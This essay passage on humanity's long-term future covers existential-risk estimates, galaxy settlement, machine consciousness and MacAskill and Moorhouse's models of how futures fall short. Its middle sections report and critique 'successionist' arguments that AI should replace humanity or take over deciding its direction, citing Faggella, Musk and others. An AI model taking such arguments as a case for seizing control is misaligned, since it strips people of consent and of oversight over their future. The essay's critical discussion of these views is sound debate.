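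David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that the usual estimates are too high. If each century has the same value and carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to complete 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the total to five, a gain of one century. With a risk of 2%, the total would rise from 49 to 50, which is the same gain. One century of perfect safety is therefore worth only one more century if the danger then returns, however large the universe is.

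Thorstad makes a related complaint in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. When Bostrom writes about lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, he means the total risk over all time. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of surviving a billion years, the average risk per century must be less than one in two million. Nobody has shown that a single generation's work could bring the risk anywhere near that low. Thorstad also doubts that people would have enough children to fill all the available space.

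The best answer to Thorstad is that risk may be high now but fall permanently after a few centuries, which would make surviving those centuries worth a great deal. Settlement is one reason to expect this, because no asteroid or supernova could destroy settlements in thousands of galaxies. But distance protects less against war or hostile machines, since whatever launched the settlers could launch weapons after them. The astronomical estimates therefore depend on both space to expand into and lasting influence, and the evidence for lasting influence is much weaker.

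### Whether the first to arrive decides

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also suggests how influence could last. In older pictures of settlement, each colony sends ships to the next star, and after thousands of such hops the colonies that expand most greedily crowd out the rest. If one civilisation launches probes directly at every galaxy, only two or three generations of replicators separate the original designers from the last star. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this leaves little opportunity for selection, so the settlers could keep the goals their makers gave them.

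Settling the universe also gives an advantage to whoever goes first. A probe that reaches an empty galaxy has time to surround stars with mirrors and prepare defences, while a later arrival may weigh only 30 grams and have hardly any fuel left. Even civilisations with no wish to expand might therefore do so to stop others from getting there first. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that leave a galaxy untouched but prevent anyone else from settling it. A government might use them even against its own people, because a group that escaped at nearly the speed of light could never be caught.

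The first civilisation to launch probes will not necessarily be the first to arrive. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe travelling at half the speed of light takes two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. A probe at 99% of the speed of light takes 1.01 billion years, so it could leave almost 990 million years later and still arrive first. An early launch guarantees arriving first only if nobody can build much faster probes afterwards, or if the first civilisation prevents rivals from launching.

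In that second case, the decision would be made in the solar system. Launching one 35-tonne probe would take more than two years of the world's energy use, at the rate Ord gives for humanity today, so no small group could do it now. A swarm of mirrors around the Sun would collect that much energy in a tiny fraction of a second. Whoever controlled the swarm could decide who left, which machines went and what goals those machines had.

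People would also find it easier to agree on rules before anyone left. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast points out that all humans still live on or just above Earth, and that their descendants will eventually be too scattered to coordinate. Getting a reply from a settlement a billion light years away would take at least two billion years. Waiting a thousand years to negotiate would lose only about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so there would be little reason to launch before reaching an agreement, unless somebody else was about to launch first.

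## Which successors would be worth spreading

Whoever launches the first probes may decide what kinds of minds fill a very large number of galaxies. The result could be better than all of human history so far if those minds live well, or worse than leaving the galaxies empty if they live badly.

Writers disagree about whether humans should have a successor at all, meaning a non-human intelligence that replaces them as the main influence on the future. Some would gladly hand over to better minds, while others think any future without humans is a loss. Some want humans to become the greater minds themselves, and some would leave the question open until humanity has thought about it for much longer.

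### Handing over to something better

The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Faggella's definition of a worthy successor as a mind so "powerful and wise" that people would happily let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life". His main argument compares consciousness, the capacity to experience anything, to a flame. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes him telling a symposium in New York that this flame may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that carries it now. He asks whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine.

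The argument assumes that being human does not in itself make someone matter more. Google co-founder Larry Page made the same assumption in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep humans in charge. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, add that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, not to be as morally valuable as possible, so some other arrangement of matter is probably better. Their "Difficult Question" is whether people should replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant way, if they could, even though all humans would die.

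Someone who accepts the argument up to that point can still answer no. A reason to create better minds isn't a reason to get rid of the existing ones. Parents may hope that their child will be wiser than they are without agreeing to die when the child grows up. Creating better minds and keeping the existing ones conflict only if there isn't room for both. Baum and Owe propose that humans and other Earth life keep the Earth and its surroundings, and that the rest of the accessible cosmos go to whatever is morally best. Even reserving the whole Milky Way would leave the successors all but one of some 20 billion galaxies. The plan's weakness is that humans would depend forever on the goodwill of much stronger neighbours.

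Even if succession to AI is inevitable, as Sutton claims, it could still be bad, and there could be reason to delay it, just as doctors are useful for delaying death even though they can't prevent it forever.

Rees makes his support conditional on the machines being conscious. Faggella titled their interview *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, though Rees's own wording is a little different. In a Scientific American article, he and a co-author write that the posthuman future looks "rather bleak" if the machines feel nothing, but that if they are conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". That is still a large step, because being conscious doesn't make a mind kind or fair, as human history shows.

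### Musk's bootloader

On 5 October 2026 Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the operating system and hands control to it. Musk had earlier used the comparison to express a worry, in a tweet that began "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" and that Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates to August 2014.

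The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some of the responses to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and said that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and burned it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's xAI, also took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species.

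Musk doesn't quite say in that sentence that humans should disappear. He doesn't mention what happens to them afterwards, and a computer keeps its bootloader once it is running. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still has concerns about AI safety. He has also called himself "very pro-human" and said that he wants humans to be "along for the ride", though that would give them no say in where it goes. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he once held that people must merge with machines to survive them. Still, his view has changed since 2014, when he hoped against the outcome he now describes as a success.

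### Keeping humans, and keeping them in charge

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects to letting a benevolent AI decide humanity's direction. She reports that many people who build AI in San Francisco regard this "handover", which humanity would survive, as one of the better outcomes. She asks when most people are supposed to have consented to such a world, what democracy would mean in it, and how people would still be useful to each other. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

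Torres thinks practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want such a handover. Torres cites no survey, but certainly nobody has asked most of them. Their consent matters even if the successors would be wonderful, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation will improve a patient's life still has to ask first.

Samuel offers a different reason for keeping humans. She argues that nothing is valuable from the point of view of the cosmos. Value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who would sacrifice people to increase the total value in the universe. It is a weaker argument against replacing humans with conscious successors, whose lives would be valuable to them too.

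The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* and treats humanness as good in itself, apart from happiness. The people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* are very happy because they take drugs, but most readers regard their world as a nightmare because it has no real human relationships. Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which any future civilisation passes if its life still resembles what Shakespeare wrote about and its members can still appreciate the plays.

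He also claims that people can't judge inhuman futures at all, and asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. But if nobody can judge such futures, nobody can know that they are bad, which undermines his description of them as horrors. His claim does suggest that choosing one would be a blind gamble, which is reason enough for caution.

Humanists also have to say how much people may change before they stop being human. Samuel, who wants a new kind of humanism, points out that the species has always been changing, and that farming reshaped human jaws. The Shakespeare Test works fairly well here, because a woman with an artificial heart and a lifespan of a thousand years might still cry at *King Lear*.

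### Becoming the successor

Transhumanists want people to use technology to live much longer, think better and perhaps eventually run as software. Under this plan, humanity would become the greater minds instead of being replaced by them.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that this would end the species just as surely. Torres divides the plan into two steps: creating or becoming a new posthuman species, and letting it replace humanity. Some people accept creating posthumans but expect ordinary humans to live alongside them. Torres finds this "coexistence view" totally implausible, because humans would be useless to the posthumans and use resources the posthumans could put to other purposes.

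If everybody chose to change, Torres would be right that Homo sapiens was gone. Whether that would be a tragedy depends on what makes extinction bad. Suppose a woman takes a treatment that doubles her memory, then another a year later that sharpens her hearing. After a hundred such steps she might no longer count as human, but nobody has died, and she may be glad of every step. The early humans whose descendants slowly became Homo sapiens no longer exist either, and few people mourn their species. Someone who values the human form itself would still see a loss.

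The criticism is more serious for people who decline to change. At the New York symposium, a biologist told Samuel that only a select group would make it through the transformation. But Torres's argument about resources is weaker than it looks. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans would give up almost nothing by leaving it to ordinary humans. They would probably do so if they cared about humans even slightly, but if they didn't care at all, even a tiny loss would be a reason to take the planet.

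### Putting off the decision

*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that MacAskill wants society to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which it could guide itself to a nearly ideal future. He would rather not choose that future yet, and people in a viatopia would not have to agree on it. They would need to be safe from catastrophe and free to argue, and nobody could be allowed to decide for everyone else.

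The case for waiting is that people know very little about what is best, while a delay of even a thousand years would put very few galaxies out of reach. Waiting doesn't require a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the writer Scott Alexander, whom Torres quotes, thinks would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood". He would instead give scientists the time they need to solve alignment.

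But keeping options open is hard. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that if AI makes industry grow explosively, settlement beyond the solar system might begin within years or decades. The first settlers would claim nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have. Keeping the decision open would require somebody powerful enough to stop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a society too anxious about moral mistakes could stifle the freedom that reflection requires. Long reflection also might not lead to agreement.

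### Brilliant machines that feel nothing

If a galaxy were full of machines that proved theorems, built enormous telescopes and wrote symphonies but had no experiences, nobody there would enjoy the symphonies or be curious about what the telescopes showed.

Nearly everyone mentioned so far would call this a failure. Faggella's flame would have gone out, and Rees would find it bleak. Transhumanists who had uploaded themselves into such machines would have died without anyone noticing. MacAskill would find it especially bad because nobody would be left who could care about correcting it. The main exceptions are people who value intelligence for its own sake. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, speaks of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. An AI researcher at Faggella's symposium told Samuel he would accept human extinction because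 the human spirit would live on in AIs, which had learned from human writing.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the machines would really feel nothing. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, describes people alive today as perhaps "one of the last rungs" on a ladder from the first cell to synthetic intelligence, and takes seriously the possibility that the top of the ladder is unconscious. Theories of consciousness give conflicting answers:

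| What makes a system conscious | A brain simulated on an ordinary computer | A machine that only talks like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Its outward behaviour | Conscious | Conscious |
| The steps by which it processes information | Conscious, if the simulation copies the right steps | Depends on its steps |
| How its physical parts affect each other | Possibly not conscious | Depends on its hardware |

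Hoel rejects the idea that behaviour is enough, relying partly on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of rulebooks. People pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he looks up which characters to send back. His replies make sense to the people outside, but he has no idea what he is saying. Hoel reports that fewer than 18% of the philosophers in a 2020 survey thought the room understood Chinese. But they weren't asked whether any machine could be conscious, and many who say no about the room might say yes about a machine that worked more like a brain.

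With Johannes Kleiner, Hoel has also published a mathematical argument that the behavioural theory can never fail a test. Testing a theory of consciousness requires a possible case in which its prediction differs from the subject's apparent experience. If behaviour simply is consciousness, no such case can exist. Being untestable is a serious fault in a scientific theory, but the theory may still be true.

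The last row of the table gives the view of integrated information theory, which Hoel helped to develop. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts influence each other so that the whole carries more information than the parts do separately. A computer could imitate everything a brain does and still fail this requirement, because its circuits are connected so differently. Hoel calls it arguably the leading theory, but it has many critics. By contrast, he quotes MacAskill as writing that the leading theories in philosophy of mind support digital consciousness.

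Asking machines whether they have feelings wouldn't settle the matter, because a language model has learned from millions of human descriptions of feelings and could produce more whether or not it felt anything. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Rees said that once robots perceive the world as well as people do, we would have no more reason to dismiss them as zombies than to dismiss other people. But much of our reason for thinking that other people feel pain is that they have brains like ours.

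If nobody knows whether such machines are conscious, Hoel is too quick to conclude that people owe them no moral consideration and should regard them as abominations. Treating a conscious machine as a tool could be a terrible wrong, and replacing humanity with an unconscious one could be a worse mistake. Waiting avoids only the second, because people can mistreat the machines they already have.

### Strangers who feel more than people do

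Suppose instead that the machines are certainly conscious, and that their joys are far deeper than any human's. They spend their lives on something no human would see the point of, such as arranging crystals in patterns. They care nothing for friendship, justice or truth.

There is some reason to think such depths of feeling are possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that Dostoevsky said a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. They suspect he exaggerated, but they also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories are an unreliable way to measure intensity, but nobody has shown that human brains have reached the limit of what a mind can feel.

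Whether this galaxy is a success depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, so for them it might be the best outcome imaginable. On an "objective list" view, which also counts things like knowledge and friendship, it would lack almost everything on the list. If a good life means getting what you want, the crystal-arrangers have very good lives. These theories usually give similar advice today, because money, health and education tend to make people happier, wiser and more able to get what they want, but a civilisation that could design minds from scratch would have to choose between them.

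This galaxy would have plenty of what Faggella calls the flame, but his word "wise" suggests that he wants more than bliss. The galaxy would fail the Shakespeare Test. Torres could add that machines that share none of our aims would not aim to leave us alone. This is the most practical objection, because the machines' happiness would not protect anyone who was in the way of the crystals.

### Asking a bacterium

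Successionists can reply that ancestors are bad judges of their descendants. If a bacterium could have decided three billion years ago whether humans were worth creating, it would have looked for sugar and rapid division. It would have rejected humans because music, love and mathematics meant nothing to it, and most people would say that it was wrong.

The leap from bacteria to humans shows that the future can contain important goods that earlier forms of life had no way of recognising. It is therefore a mistake to demand that our successors share every human aim, since the best things in their lives may be as far beyond us as a string quartet is beyond E. coli.

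The comparison with bacteria is misleading, however. As far as anyone knows, nothing matters to bacteria, while humans have plans and people they love, so they can be wronged in ways that bacteria can't. Humans also didn't replace bacteria, which still thrive, including inside us.

Another problem is that people judge by human standards when they conclude that humans were worth it. The crystal-arrangers would reach the same conclusion about themselves by their own standards, and the machines that feel nothing could still produce a favorable report on themselves. If approval by the descendants were enough, the test could not rule out any successor that approved of itself.

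A chicken would be better placed than a bacterium to judge the leap to human intelligence, because it can probably suffer and has to live in a world that a more intelligent species runs. Tens of billions of farm animals live miserable lives each year, and if they could judge whether humans were worth it, they might well say no. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farm animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Faced with a possible superintelligence, humans are now in a position more like the chicken's than the bacterium's, because they have something to lose.

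### Why a good future might still fall far short

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most futures in which humanity survives would be much worse than the best it could achieve. They define a best feasible future as one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things could turn out. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%.

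A future could have a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war, hardly any suffering and a restored natural world, and still contain a moral disaster that nobody in it noticed. People might own conscious software as property. If they gave it the vote instead, it could quickly outnumber them and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. They might also have settled too few other planets or divided them unfairly. In each case, avoiding one possible mistake risks the opposite one.

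One simple model treats the value of the future as a product:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

- **V** is the value of the future.
- **x₁** to **x_N** are scores between 0 and 1 for separate factors, such as freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds.
- **N** is the number of factors.

If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average value of V is (1/2)^N. With five factors, that is about 0.03, while a future in the top 0.1% reaches about 0.48. A future that scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth would be worth only 0.066, although its average score is 0.74.

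This result comes almost entirely from multiplying the scores. With five factors, fewer than 2% of futures reach half the value of that top 0.1%. If the value were the average of the same five scores instead of their product, about 69% would. So the model shows what follows if one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise good future, but it doesn't show that one can. Chronic pain can spoil an otherwise good life, which supports multiplying, but losing one good thing rarely makes all the others worthless.

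MacAskill and Moorhouse make a separate argument for people who think value grows in proportion to the resources used well. On this view, a mostly great future has to use most of the reachable universe for something close to the best possible purpose. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones, as the best experiences seem far better than ordinary ones. If so, almost any other use, however pleasant, would waste most of the potential.

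They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. By their definition, anyone who calls the world of a hundred billion happy people less than half as good as a eutopia must prefer a coin toss between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of that world. Many people would refuse the coin toss, so they would have to rate that world at least half as good as a eutopia. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren. Today's world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and it would still be lovely to live in.

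### Spreading suffering

The product model never scores a future below zero, which *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls a major mistake. The worst future the model allows is worth about as much as extinction. But a future with more misery than happiness would be worse than extinction, and settlement could spread it across billions of galaxies.

Factory farming shows how suffering could spread on a large scale without anyone wanting it. People wanted cheap meat, the animals had no say, and the industry grew with human wealth. Digital minds, which would be much easier to multiply than farm animals, could be in a similar position if they can suffer and their owners treat them as software.

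A small chance of a very bad future can outweigh a large chance of a good one. Suppose a settled universe has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, while an empty universe is worth 0. The expected value of settling it is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than leaving it empty. If careful preparation cut the chance of the bad outcome to 5%, the expected value would rise to 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

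How much suffering would spoil an otherwise good future depends on the moral view. Some views limit how much good a future can contain, which makes a nearly ideal future easier to reach. But some of these views count bad things separately from good ones. For one natural version, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends would keep the future from being mostly great. With 20 billion galaxies of about 100 billion stars each, that is roughly a fifth of the resources of a single star. Most people would find this standard absurdly strict, though the people who suffered as a result might not.

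People who give suffering the most weight may conclude that nobody should settle other stars and that most of the cosmos should stay a nature reserve. Baum and Owe are sceptical of leaving the whole cosmos as it is. They argue that hardly anyone would think it good to turn the Earth into another dead planet, so it seems good to turn dead planets into something like the Earth. But the Earth also has factory farms, so much depends on which parts of it the settlers would copy.
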